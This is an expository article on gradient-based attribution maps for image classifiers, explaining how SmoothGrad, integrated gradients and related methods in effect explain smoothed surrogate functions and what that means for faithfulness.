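# Smooth surrogates in gradient-based explanations of neural networks

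## Why raw gradients look noisy, and what a surrogate is

An attribution map explains one output of a neural network by giving each input feature a number that should reflect how much the feature mattered. In an image classifier the features are pixels, so one can draw the map as a picture in which the important pixels are bright. The simplest attribution map is the raw gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. It is exact and takes only one backward pass through the network to compute, but the picture usually looks like television static. Over the past decade or so, researchers have proposed many methods that give cleaner pictures. Most of them can be read as explaining a smoother substitute for the network, called a surrogate. An explanation of the surrogate may not hold for the network itself.

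### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier receives an image x as a list of numbers, 150,528 of them for a colour image 224 pixels square. It computes a score for every class it can recognise ("gazelle", "spoon"), and these scores are the logits. A last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. In between lie layers of a standard form, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write out for any depth. With three layers it is

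f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

The matrices W and offsets b are learned in training, and φ is an activation function, which acts on each number separately. A common choice in vision is the ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z). Its slope is 0 for negative z and jumps to 1 for positive z.

Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes derivatives in such a network. It applies the chain rule from the output back to the pixels, and at each ReLU it multiplies by the slope there, so a unit either passes the gradient on unchanged or blocks it. If f stands for a single logit, the raw gradient of the three-layer network is

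∇f(x) = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of ones and zeros that record which units were active for this particular image. The offsets have dropped out, except that they help to decide which units are active. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is simply linear in x and the gradient does not change at all. When a unit does switch, the gradient jumps.

The gradient ∇f(x) can serve as an explanation because it gives the best linear approximation to f near the image: f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·ε for a tiny change ε. Each entry then acts as a coefficient in a linear model. The gradient is a reasonable starting point, but nothing establishes it as the right explanation. Wang and colleagues point out that, without further conditions, there are infinitely many ways to divide one prediction among many features.

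In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) show the raw gradient map for the class "gazelle" on a photograph of a gazelle. The bright pixels match the animal only roughly, and many seem randomly placed. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still describes raw gradient maps as noisy and cluttered.

### Small ripples, large slopes

Part of the trouble comes from differentiation itself. Take a function of one variable,

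f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

On a graph, the function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) looks like the straight line y = x, because the ripple has a height of only 0.01. But its derivative is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. The slope is negative at about 47 per cent of points even though the function rises overall, so someone who read the derivative at a single point as "the effect of x" would get the sign wrong nearly half the time.

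In general, a ripple of height a and frequency k contributes a slope of up to a·k. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes this in terms of signal processing. Taking the gradient of a function multiplies each of its component waves by that wave's frequency, so the gradient acts as a high-pass filter. As a result, high-frequency components that contribute almost nothing to the output can dominate the map.

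Like a small, rapid sine wave, a dense row of shallow kinks in a ReLU network makes the derivative fluctuate sharply while barely changing the output. Smilkov and colleagues looked for this effect in a real classifier. They took one image and gradually changed all its pixel values in a random direction, by so little that the first and last images look identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for one fixed pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient.

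Depth makes this worse, at least before training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built toy networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer, gave them random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled Brownian motion, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it was hard to distinguish from white noise.

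They explain this by counting paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over all paths through active units, with each path contributing the product of its weights. For two typical inputs, half the units in a layer are active for each and a quarter are active for both, so each layer halves the share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other. After L layers the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, about one in a thousand at ten layers. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input forward past the layer, slow this decay. With batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network) and a further rescaling as well, the correlation falls only to roughly 1/√L.

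The evidence does not quite establish that this shattering is why deep networks have noisy maps. The theorem covers networks at initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease in training. The theorem also concerns the gradients at two different inputs, whereas the grain in a map is variation between neighbouring pixels within one gradient. When Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) varied the depth of trained networks in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, the fineness of the grain hardly changed.

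### Two readings of the noise

Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that the noise may come from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the derivatives, and that an average over a small neighbourhood would be more informative than the value at one point. They also allow that the maps may be accurate, and that certain scattered pixels may be central to how the network decides.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue for this second possibility. They say the grain shows that the network relies on sharp transitions, where its output changes abruptly, and they note that classifiers sometimes depend on individual pixels. Their main theorem connects two easily confused kinds of frequency. The first is how abruptly the output changes as pixel values change, and the second is how finely the gradient map varies from one pixel to the next. In images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated,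 more of the first should bring more of the second. As evidence, they trained networks that differed only in the sharpness of the activation function, and the sharper ones had grainier maps. The proof uses an idealised mathematical model of networks, and they advise caution where that model describes real networks poorly.

The best evidence for the other side comes from *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023), which traced much of the fine grain to max-pooling. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so the gradient flows back to just one position in the patch. Average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly, produced much less grain. An untrained ResNet50 (a standard image network) showed a similar pattern to the trained one, which makes it harder to argue that the grain is something the network has learned to use.

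Muzellec and colleagues then filtered the fine-grained variation out of the gradient. The filtered gradient predicted the network's response to small input changes almost as well as the original. Its score on a test that inserts and deletes pixels in order of importance rose from 0.18 to 0.28, but they had chosen the filter strength to maximise that score, though on separate images. On a second test, the score barely changed (0.40 before, 0.39 after).

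The two readings conflict less than they seem to. In the ripple example, a slope of 11 is correct but useless for predicting what happens if x moves by 0.1. A fluctuation that max-pooling causes is still a property of the function the network computes, whether or not training put it there. If "reliance" means only that the output has a steep slope at this point, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues are right almost by definition. If it means that the fine structure affects decisions when the input changes by a realistic amount, the question is empirical, and Muzellec and colleagues have some evidence that much of the fine structure has no such effect.

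The amount of noise also depends on how the network was trained. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. Ordinary training gives noisy maps, while adversarial training gives sparse ones. According to the paper, this is because the usual form of adversarial training in effect penalises the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The derivative is the same operation in both cases, so taking derivatives cannot be the only cause of the noise.

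### Surrogates and the explanation gap

A surrogate is the function, or the altered network, that an attribution map in effect describes in place of the original. In the ripple example the obvious surrogate is g(x) = x, with a slope of 1 everywhere. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues measure the distance between a network f and its surrogate g by the explanation gap,

G(f, g) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇g(x)‖² dx

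where the integral runs over the data. In words: take the difference between the two gradients at each image, square its length, and add up. The gap grows with the number of input features and depends on the dataset, so one cannot compare raw values across datasets.

For the raw gradient, the surrogate is the network itself, g = f, so the gap is zero by definition. This is not evidence that the raw gradient is a good explanation. The gap measures distance from the raw gradient, so a large gap matters little to anyone who thinks the raw gradient is full of meaningless fluctuation. Two functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. For example, x + 0.01 sin(1000x) and x never differ by more than 0.01, yet the squared difference of their slopes averages 50.

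Many attribution methods produce maps that are not the gradients of any single function. Any one map is the gradient of some linear function, but a method produces a map for every image. For all of these maps to be gradients of the same function, the changes they predict along any closed loop in the space of images must add up to zero, because the function returns to its starting value.

Even a small change to a gradient map can produce a map that is not the gradient of any function. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, whose gradient is (x₂, x₁). People often take absolute values before drawing the map, which turns it into (−x₂, x₁) where x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative. Integrating this field around a closed loop in that region gives twice the enclosed area, with a sign that depends on the loop's direction. The integral of a gradient around a closed loop is always zero, so no function has this field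 as its gradient.

The term "surrogate" is sometimes exact and sometimes loose. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish the two cases for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Averaging the signed gradients gives exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the network, but averaging their absolute values does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. In the exact case, one can examine what the surrogate predicts and how well it classifies. In the loose case, there may be no function to examine, in which case the explanation gap is at best an analogy. Because the surrogate is usually unavailable in practice, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues estimate the gap indirectly, from how much a method changes the average spatial frequency of the map.

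### Three routes to a smoother map

They distinguish three ways of making a surrogate: averaging over a perturbation distribution (a probability distribution of altered inputs or weights), differentiating only a subnetwork, and modifying the network's structure, which here includes its activation functions and its rules for passing gradients backwards.

| Route | What takes the network's place | Methods |
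|---|---|---|
| Averaging over perturbations | An average of the network over many altered versions of the input or the weights | SmoothGrad (noisy inputs); integrated gradients (inputs along a path from a reference image); NoiseGrad (noisy weights) |
| Using a subnetwork | The layers above a chosen internal layer | Grad-CAM |
| Modifying the structure | A network with other activation functions or other backward rules | Guided backpropagation; layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP); DeepLIFT; smooth activations |

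The classification of guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, is open to dispute. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues classify it as a perturbation method, but it changes the backward rule at each ReLU without any sampling or averaging. Sarpong and Commey list it as a "rule-modified" derivative, and the table follows them.

### What faithfulness is, and what it is not

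Faithfulness is how well an attribution map reflects what the original network computes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define it in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Two other desirable properties are easy to mistake for faithfulness.

A gradient map can look clean and object-shaped for reasons that have little to do with the decision. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) hypothesizes that gradients look structured when the logits happen to encode a good model of what images of each class look like. Adding the same function h(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but adds ∇h(x) to every raw gradient. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore, in principle, have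 raw gradient maps that look quite different, one clean and the other noisy.

The other is agreement with human expectation, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls plausibility. The paper warns against conflating it with faithfulness, and suggests that the worst case may be an explanation that convinces people but misdescribes the model. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map would highlight the snow. A person who expects it to highlight the animal's face would call the map bad, even though the fault lies in the classifier.

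This matters because much of the early evidence was visual. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare with, so they judged maps by whether the highlights fell on the object and moved when a different class was explained. Both checks are sensible, but a faithful map of the wolf classifier would score poorly on the first.

Numerical tests don't rely on the human eye, but they don't settle which explanation is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three well-known criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of these are sufficiency, which tests whether the selected features are enough to sustain the prediction, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether removing them destroys it. If an image contains two clues and either is enough for the prediction, an explanation that selects only one passes the first test perfectly but fails the second, because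 the other clue still sustains the prediction. The raw gradient also gets conflicting results. Its explanation gap is zero, the best possible value, but on the insertion-and-deletion test of Muzellec and colleagues it had the lowest score of the thirteen unfiltered methods they tried on ResNet50.

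## SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input

SmoothGrad computes the gradient at many noisy copies of an image and averages the results. It requires no retraining or other changes to the network, and it combines with almost any other gradient method. Its surrogate, a blurred version of the network itself, is also unusually easy to write down.

### The procedure and its first tests

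To explain an output f at an image x, one draws n noise patterns ε₁, …, εₙ. Each entry of each pattern is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The SmoothGrad map is

SG(x) = (1/n) [∇f(x + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ)]

The user has to choose the noise level σ and the number of samples n. Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a percentage of the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values. They found that 10 to 20 per cent gave sharp maps that kept the structure of the image, although the best level varied from image to image. They saw little change beyond 50 samples, so a map takes about 50 backward passes instead of one.

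They made these choices by eye. Their main test network was Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. On a random sample of 200 images, they found the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than those from raw gradients or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps on some images but tended to fail on those with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most.

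To test class sensitivity, they used images with two recognisable objects, such as a cat and a dog. They computed a map for each class, rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. SmoothGrad separated the objects better than the other methods, though this was again judged only by eye.

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured one reason why SmoothGrad works, but acknowledged that noise might instead simply affect some textures more than others. They also found that adding noise to the training images gave cleaner maps, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest. Training with noise changes the network itself, so the cleaner raw gradients it produces don't involve a surrogate.

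### The gradient of a blurred network

Let f_σ(x) be the average output of the network over noisy copies of x:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] = ∫ f(x + ε) p(ε) dε

where p is the density of the noise. This operation is a convolution of f with a Gaussian, the same operation that blurs a photograph, except that here it blurs a function over the space of all images. Differentiating both sides with respect to x, and moving the derivative inside the integral, gives

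∇f_σ(x) = ∫ ∇f(x + ε) p(ε) dε = E[∇f(x + ε)]

The SmoothGrad map converges to the right-hand side as n grows. The surrogate is therefore f_σ, and the expected map is its exact gradient. Sarpong and Commey state that moving the derivative inside the expectation requires the gradient of f to grow no faster than a polynomial. A ReLU network meets this condition because its gradient takes only finitely many values. The kinks don't affect the result, because the noisy input has zero probability of landing on one.

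When a single ReLU is averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to its input z, the slope of the averaged function is Φ(z/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The ReLU's jump in slope from 0 to 1 becomes a gradual rise a few σ wide.

With 50 samples, the map only estimates the gradient of the average output, and the random error in each entry is about 14 per cent (1/√50) of the spread of the gradient across noisy copies. The identity also requires σ to be the same for every image. If software sets σ from each image's own range of pixel values, the width of the blur changes with x, and the map is no longer exactly the gradient of the average output.

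The ripple function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) makes the effect of σ concrete. Averaging a sine wave of frequency k over Gaussian noise leaves a wave of the same frequency, with its height multiplied by exp(−σ²k²/2). The slope of the surrogate, with k = 1000, is

f_σ′(x) = 1 + 10 exp(−σ²k²/2) cos(kx)

| σ | Share of the ripple left in the slope | Range of the surrogate's slope | Average squared difference from the true slope |
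|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −9 to 11 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 61% | −5.1 to 7.1 | 7.7 |
| 0.002 | 14% | −0.4 to 2.4 | 37 |
| 0.005 | 0.0004% | 1.0 | 50 |

At σ = 0.005 the ripple is almost gone. The last column shows the explanation gap per unit of x, which rises as the slope becomes more useful. The amount of shrinkage depends only on frequency, so the blur shrinks a sharp transition that matters to the decision by the same factor as a meaningless ripple of the same frequency.

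Noisy copies of an image nearly always lie far from the original image x, unlike in one dimension, where most noisy samples fall close to x. A noise pattern with 150,528 independent entries nearly always has a length close to σ√150,528, or 388σ. At 20 per cent noise, this is about 78 times the full range of a pixel, or a fifth of the largest possible distance between two images. SmoothGrad therefore averages over images with visible static, whereas the fluctuations that motivated it appeared under changes too small to see.

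Checking whether the network still recognises the object despite the noise is easy, because the forward passes on the noisy copies already produce 50 values of each logit, and their mean estimates f_σ(x). If the explained class no longer has the highest mean logit, the map describes a surrogate that would classify the image differently.

### Absolute values and squares

The derivation holds for signed gradients, but Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures on ImageNet from absolute values. They suggest that the sign depends on context. For example, a brighter pixel is evidence for "ball" if the ball is white on a dark background, but evidence against it if the ball is dark on a bright background.

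SmoothGrad's result depends on whether one averages the gradients before or after taking their absolute values. Averaging first keeps the signed map available, so taking absolute values for display removes information only from the picture. Sarpong and Commey's formula for SmoothGrad takes absolute values first, which prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling. In the ripple example with σ = 0.005, the signed slopes average 1, while the absolute slopes average 6.4, most of which comes from the ripple.

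SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant that averages the squares of the gradient entries, has the same property. For any gradient entry g,

E[g²] = (E[g])² + Var(g)

so the variant takes the square of the ordinary SmoothGrad value and adds the variance of the gradient across noisy copies. That variance is an attribution method of its own, VarGrad, which highlights the pixels where the gradient is unstable. In the ripple example the average square is 51, of which the upward trend contributes 1 and the ripple 50. Squaring thus restores much of what the averaging would have removed.

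Squared maps also lack a surrogate function in general. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the expected squared map is (x₂² + σ², x₁² + σ²). If this were the gradient of some function, the first entry would change with x₂ at the same rate as the second changes with x₁, but the two rates are 2x₂ and 2x₁, which differ unless x₁ = x₂.

In their spectral analysis, Mehrpanah and colleagues nevertheless argue for squaring the gradients before averaging. Gaussian noise is symmetric around the image, so a signed average misses any response that is the same in both directions. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, the slopes at ε and −ε cancel, so SmoothGrad returns 0 at every noise level, although any change to x raises the output. The average squared gradient is 4σ², which registers the response. However, squaring also keeps the ripples that a signed average would cancel.

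### A band of frequencies

The gradient, as a high-pass filter, multiplies each wave in the network's output by its frequency k (with respect to pixel values, not across the image). Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the wave again, by exp(−σ²k²/2). The combined factor,

k exp(−σ²k²/2)

is small at low frequencies, peaks at k = 1/σ, and then falls towards zero. The noise is a low-pass filter, and together with the gradient it forms a band-pass filter. At σ = 0.001 the band has its centre exactly on the ripple with k = 1000. At σ = 0.005 the centre has moved to k = 200.

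A map made at one noise level therefore mainly shows one band, and a different σ can produce a different explanation of the same prediction. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that squared maps of the same photograph, made with ResNet-50, look quite different as the settings change. They warn against tuning σ until the map matches what one expects.

They also argue that two pixels can swap ranks. For squared gradients they derive the weight ω² exp(−8π²σ²ω²), where ω is the frequency in cycles per unit of pixel value. Suppose two pixels contribute equally overall, but the output oscillates at frequency 1 in the first pixel and at frequency 3 in the second. Without noise their attributions are 1 and 9. With noise they are exp(−8π²σ²) and 9 exp(−72π²σ²), which are equal when

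64π²σ² = ln 9, or σ ≈ 0.059

The second pixel ranks higher below that level, and the first ranks higher above it. At σ = 0.1, the first pixel's score is about sixty times the second's.

However, the formula behind this calculation is not exact, because its derivation in effect smooths the slopes before squaring them, whereas SmoothGrad-Squared squares them first. For a pure wave, the true average of the squared slope approaches half the square of the steepest slope as the noise grows, rather than zero. At high noise the second pixel therefore keeps nine times the attribution of the first, and no reversal occurs at 0.059.

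The reversal does occur for ordinary signed SmoothGrad. If both waves are at their steepest point, the attributions are in the ratio 1 to 3 without noise, equal at σ ≈ 0.083, and in the opposite order at larger σ. The broader warning about σ therefore still holds, but for squared maps it needs another explanation, possibly that stronger noise moves the samples into regions where the network behaves differently.

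Mehrpanah and colleagues offer two remedies. The first picks the noise level at which the band best matches the classifier's own spectrum, a calculation that relies on the inexact formula. The second, SpectralLens, averages squared maps over noise levels between 0 and 1, so it doesn't depend on any single σ, but it requires choosing how much weight each level receives.

The proof of their theorem that "any perturbation is a low-pass filter" assumes that the perturbation distribution has a density, as Gaussian noise does. This excludes methods that switch pixels on and off with discrete masks, such as RISE and occlusion, although both are discussed within the same framework. Suppose a pixel's value either stays the same or shifts by a fixed amount d, with equal probability. A wave that completes a whole number of cycles over an interval of length d has the same height at both values, so averaging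 leaves it unchanged, however high its frequency.

### Noise that leaves the valid range

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it can push pixel values outside their valid range. This happens about half the time for a black pixel, which is already at the bottom of the range, but only about 1 per cent of the time for a mid-grey pixel at 20 per cent noise.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, measured how often the added noise pushes pixel values outside the valid range. They made 50 noisy copies of each of 1,000 random ImageNet images at the 20 per cent noise level. Every image produced some invalid values, and 12.6 per cent of all pixel values were invalid. They argue that gradients at such inputs are meaningless and cause the grain that remains in SmoothGrad maps however many samples one takes.

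Their remedy, AdaptGrad, sets each pixel's noise level, σ, in proportion to the distance between the pixel's value and the nearer end of the valid range. At the setting they recommend, σ is that distance divided by about 2.24. For pixel values spread evenly over the range, this cuts the expected share of invalid values from 16 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

Because the nearer end of the pixel range sets the noise level, AdaptGrad adds no noise to a fully black or fully white pixel, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave more of the original gradient noise in place. The AdaptGrad map is also no longer the exact gradient of the smooth surrogate. The noise now depends on x, so the gradient of the average output contains an extra term for the change in noise level, which the map omits.

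The evidence for AdaptGrad concerns appearance more than faithfulness. On VGG16, an older image classifier, its maps scored 0.561 for sparseness, against 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the raw gradient. Sparseness measures how much a map concentrates on a few pixels, and a map could score well by concentrating on the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues say that such scores evaluate an explanation only indirectly. Keeping pixel values within the valid range also doesn't make a noisy image realistic, since an image full of grey static can meet that condition and still look like nothing in the training data.

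### Averaging features that move

Averaging pixel by pixel works best when noise makes each attribution fluctuate around a fixed value without changing its location. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* that noise can also move the attributions.

One study examined a neural weather model that covers France on a grid with points about 2.5 kilometres apart. The output to explain was rainfall around Paris, and the input was the west–east wind at high altitude. The researchers added noise to the wind field, at levels from 0.1 to 1, and tracked the centre of mass of the gradient map. At noise levels below 0.4, the forecast error grew by less than 1 per cent, but the centre moved by 10 to 15 kilometres on average. When the model fed its own forecasts back in to predict five hours ahead, the displacement reached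 about 115 kilometres.

Max-pooling is part of the explanation, because a little noise can change which value in a patch is the largest, and the gradient then flows back to a different position. Attention layers weight the links between locations according to the input, so in networks that have them, noise can also change these weights and redirect the gradient.

If one noisy copy puts all the attribution at position 10 and another puts it all at position 14, the pointwise average has two peaks of half the height. WassersteinGrad instead treats each map as a distribution of mass and finds the distribution that all the maps can be turned into with the least total movement, measured as mass times squared distance. Here it gives a single peak at position 12. The method first takes absolute values and rescales each map to sum to 1, so it discards the signs and overall size of the gradients. One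 version restores them by multiplying the result by the raw gradient.

WassersteinGrad was much more stable than SmoothGrad. Essafouri and colleagues report that, for one-hour forecasts, one measure of how much the pattern shifts under small input changes was about 21 times lower. WassersteinGrad was only slightly more faithful, scoring 0.762 against SmoothGrad's 0.757 on a pixel-removal test over 100 heavy-rain events forecast five hours ahead, with standard errors of about 0.016.

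The blurred average is still the correct gradient of the blurred network, so the displacement does not contradict the derivation of f_σ, but the average may resemble none of the individual maps. The transport-based average can also resemble none of them, since neither map in the example had any attribution at position 12. The measurements come from one weather model and one pairing of input and output, so how far attributions move in image classifiers is still unknown.

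### Predicting larger changes

The strongest results in favour of smoothing concern how well a map predicts the network's response to changes of appreciable size. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the infidelity of an attribution map Φ as

INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[(I·Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here, I is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution the user chooses. The product I·Φ(x) is the change in output that the map predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. Lower values are better.

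In the ripple example at x = 0, the raw gradient is 11 and a well-smoothed gradient is 1. For changes with a standard deviation of 0.1, the raw gradient has an infidelity of about 1.0 and the smoothed one about 0.00005. For changes with a standard deviation of 0.0001, the order reverses, with an infidelity of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for the raw gradient and about 10⁻⁶ for the smoothed one. Yeh and colleagues prove the second result in general, showing that as changes to one feature at a time shrink towards zero, the map with the lowest infidelity is the raw gradient.

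In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) connect SmoothGrad to LIME, a method that uses no gradients. LIME explains a prediction by perturbing the input, recording the outputs, and fitting a simple model to them. Their variant, C-LIME, draws Gaussian perturbations around x and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. With the same noise and unlimited samples, the linear model's coefficients equal the SmoothGrad map.

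With one feature, the proof takes two steps. The Gaussian density satisfies p′(ε) = −(ε/σ²) p(ε), so integration by parts gives

E[f′(x + ε)] = −∫ f(x + ε) p′(ε) dε = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ²

The same expression, the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input, gives the slope of a least-squares line. SmoothGrad can therefore be read as either the gradient of one blurred network or the slope of the straight line (in many dimensions, the plane) that best fits the original network around each image.

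The same calculation links SmoothGrad to infidelity. Minimising infidelity is also a least-squares problem, and if the change I is Gaussian with mean zero, the term f(x) averages out and the solution is again E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ². So SmoothGrad with noise level σ has the lowest infidelity of any map when the changes come from that same noise. But the lowest possible infidelity can still be high if no linear map fits the network well, and Gaussian noise is only one kind of change. Measuring the effect of removing part of an image requires a different distribution. For that purpose, Yeh and colleagues designed a map around the removal of random squares, because most of what a single missing pixel contained can be inferred from its neighbours.

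They also examine what happens when one smooths an existing explanation. Their second measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map when the input moves by at most a distance r:

SENS(Φ, f, x, r) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Low sensitivity alone does not make a map good, since a map that never changes has a sensitivity of zero. But Yeh and colleagues show that moderate smoothing can lower both sensitivity and infidelity, and in their experiments both improved in most cases. Heavy smoothing, however, can make the map inaccurate. For f(x) = sin x at x = 0, the true slope is 1, but smoothing with σ = 3 gives a slope of 0.011. The resulting map is very stable but misses about 99 per cent of the response to a small change.

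Agarwal and colleagues state that if the gradient of f never exceeds a length G, the SmoothGrad maps of two inputs differ by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs. The factor of one half is too small. For f(x) = |x|, where G = 1, the SmoothGrad value changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at zero. The bound holds with 0.80 in place of 0.5. Doubling the noise still halves the bound, which still does not depend on the number of features. The bound applies to the expected map, so a map computed from few samples can vary more.

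Their experiments used networks with two layers of ten units, on one synthetic dataset and two tables of business data with 11 and 15 features. SmoothGrad and C-LIME nearly agreed after about 100 perturbations. C-LIME is much harder to use on an image with 150,528 features, because a least-squares fit has no unique solution when there are fewer samples than features. According to their theory, the number of samples SmoothGrad needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

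## Integrated gradients and NoiseGrad: averaging along a path or over weights

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Averaging over a different perturbation distribution gives a different surrogate, and so changes what the map describes. Integrated gradients averages over a series of images between a reference input, such as a black image, and the image being explained. NoiseGrad keeps the image fixed and averages over copies of the network with slightly altered weights.

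### The path integral and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a way to divide a network's output among its input features. Call the reference s. As α runs from 0 to 1, the point s + α(x − s) travels in a straight line from s to x. If s is black, the points on this line are copies of the photograph that brighten from black to normal exposure. The attribution of feature i is

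IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − sᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(s + α(x − s)) dα

where ∂ᵢf is the raw gradient's entry for feature i. The integral is the average of that entry along the path, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels.

These attributions add up to f(x) − f(s), the property known as completeness. To prove it, let h(α) = f(s + α(x − s)) be the output along the path. By the chain rule,

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − sᵢ) ∂ᵢf(s + α(x − s))

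Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0) = f(x) − f(s) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. The equality also holds for a ReLU network, because h is continuous and has kinks at only finitely many points. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximates the integral, and comparing the total attribution with f(x) − f(s) shows whether there were enough steps.

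Sundararajan and colleagues motivate integrated gradients with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the raw gradient is 0, which suggests that x does not matter, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Along the path from a reference of 0 to x = 2, the slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

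### The surrogate behind the path average

Before the multiplication by x − s, the path-averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a surrogate function:

F(x) = ∫₀¹ [f(s + α(x − s)) − f(s)]/α dα

Differentiating the integrand with respect to xᵢ brings out a factor α, which cancels the division by α:

∂ᵢF(x) = ∫₀¹ (1/α) · α · ∂ᵢf(s + α(x − s)) dα = ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(s + α(x − s)) dα

Subtracting f(s) keeps the integral finite, because the difference shrinks at least as fast as α near the reference. The result holds only if s is the same for every image. If s depends on x, as a blurred copy of x does, the derivative has additional terms.

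For the saturating function, F(x) equals x up to 1 and 1 + ln x beyond. At x = 2, the surrogate F has reached 1.69 and is still rising with slope 0.5, whereas the network's output has been flat since x = 1. F is therefore a poor guide to the network's output. With a single feature, the slope of F at x equals the slope of the straight line joining the reference and input points on the graph of f. In the earlier ripple example, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) with s = 0, this slope is 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x)/x. Near x = 1 it stays between 0.99 and 1.01, so the raw gradient's swings almost disappear.

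Multiplying by x − s usually produces a map that is not the gradient of any surrogate. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ with a reference of zero, F is x₁x₂/2, and both attributions also equal x₁x₂/2. The first changes with x₂ at the rate x₁/2 and the second with x₁ at the rate x₂/2. These rates generally differ, so, as with squared SmoothGrad maps, no function has these attributions as its gradient. Integrated gradients therefore has completeness with the multiplication and an exact surrogate without it.

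### What the straight path costs

Any smooth path from s to x gives complete attributions, because the completeness proof doesn't require a straight one. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry. If two features play the same role in the function, and their values match each other in the input and in the reference, they should receive equal attributions. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every function, though averages over several paths can guarantee it too. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economics, switches features from their reference values to their input values one at a time and averages over all possible orders. For min(x₁, x₂) with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley–Shubik gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over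 the other is somewhat subjective.

The choice of reference matters at least as much. In the saturating example, moving the reference from 0 to 1 reduces the attribution at x = 2 from 1 to 0, because the output is the same at 1 and 2. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a score near zero, and suggest a black image for object recognition. But with a black reference, a black pixel in the input has xᵢ = sᵢ and receives zero attribution, even if its blackness identifies the object.

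Images on the path may also look unlike anything in the training data. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) plotted the output along the path for one photograph and found that it hardly changed after α = 0.3. By completeness, nearly all of that photograph's total attribution came from versions of it at less than a third of normal brightness.

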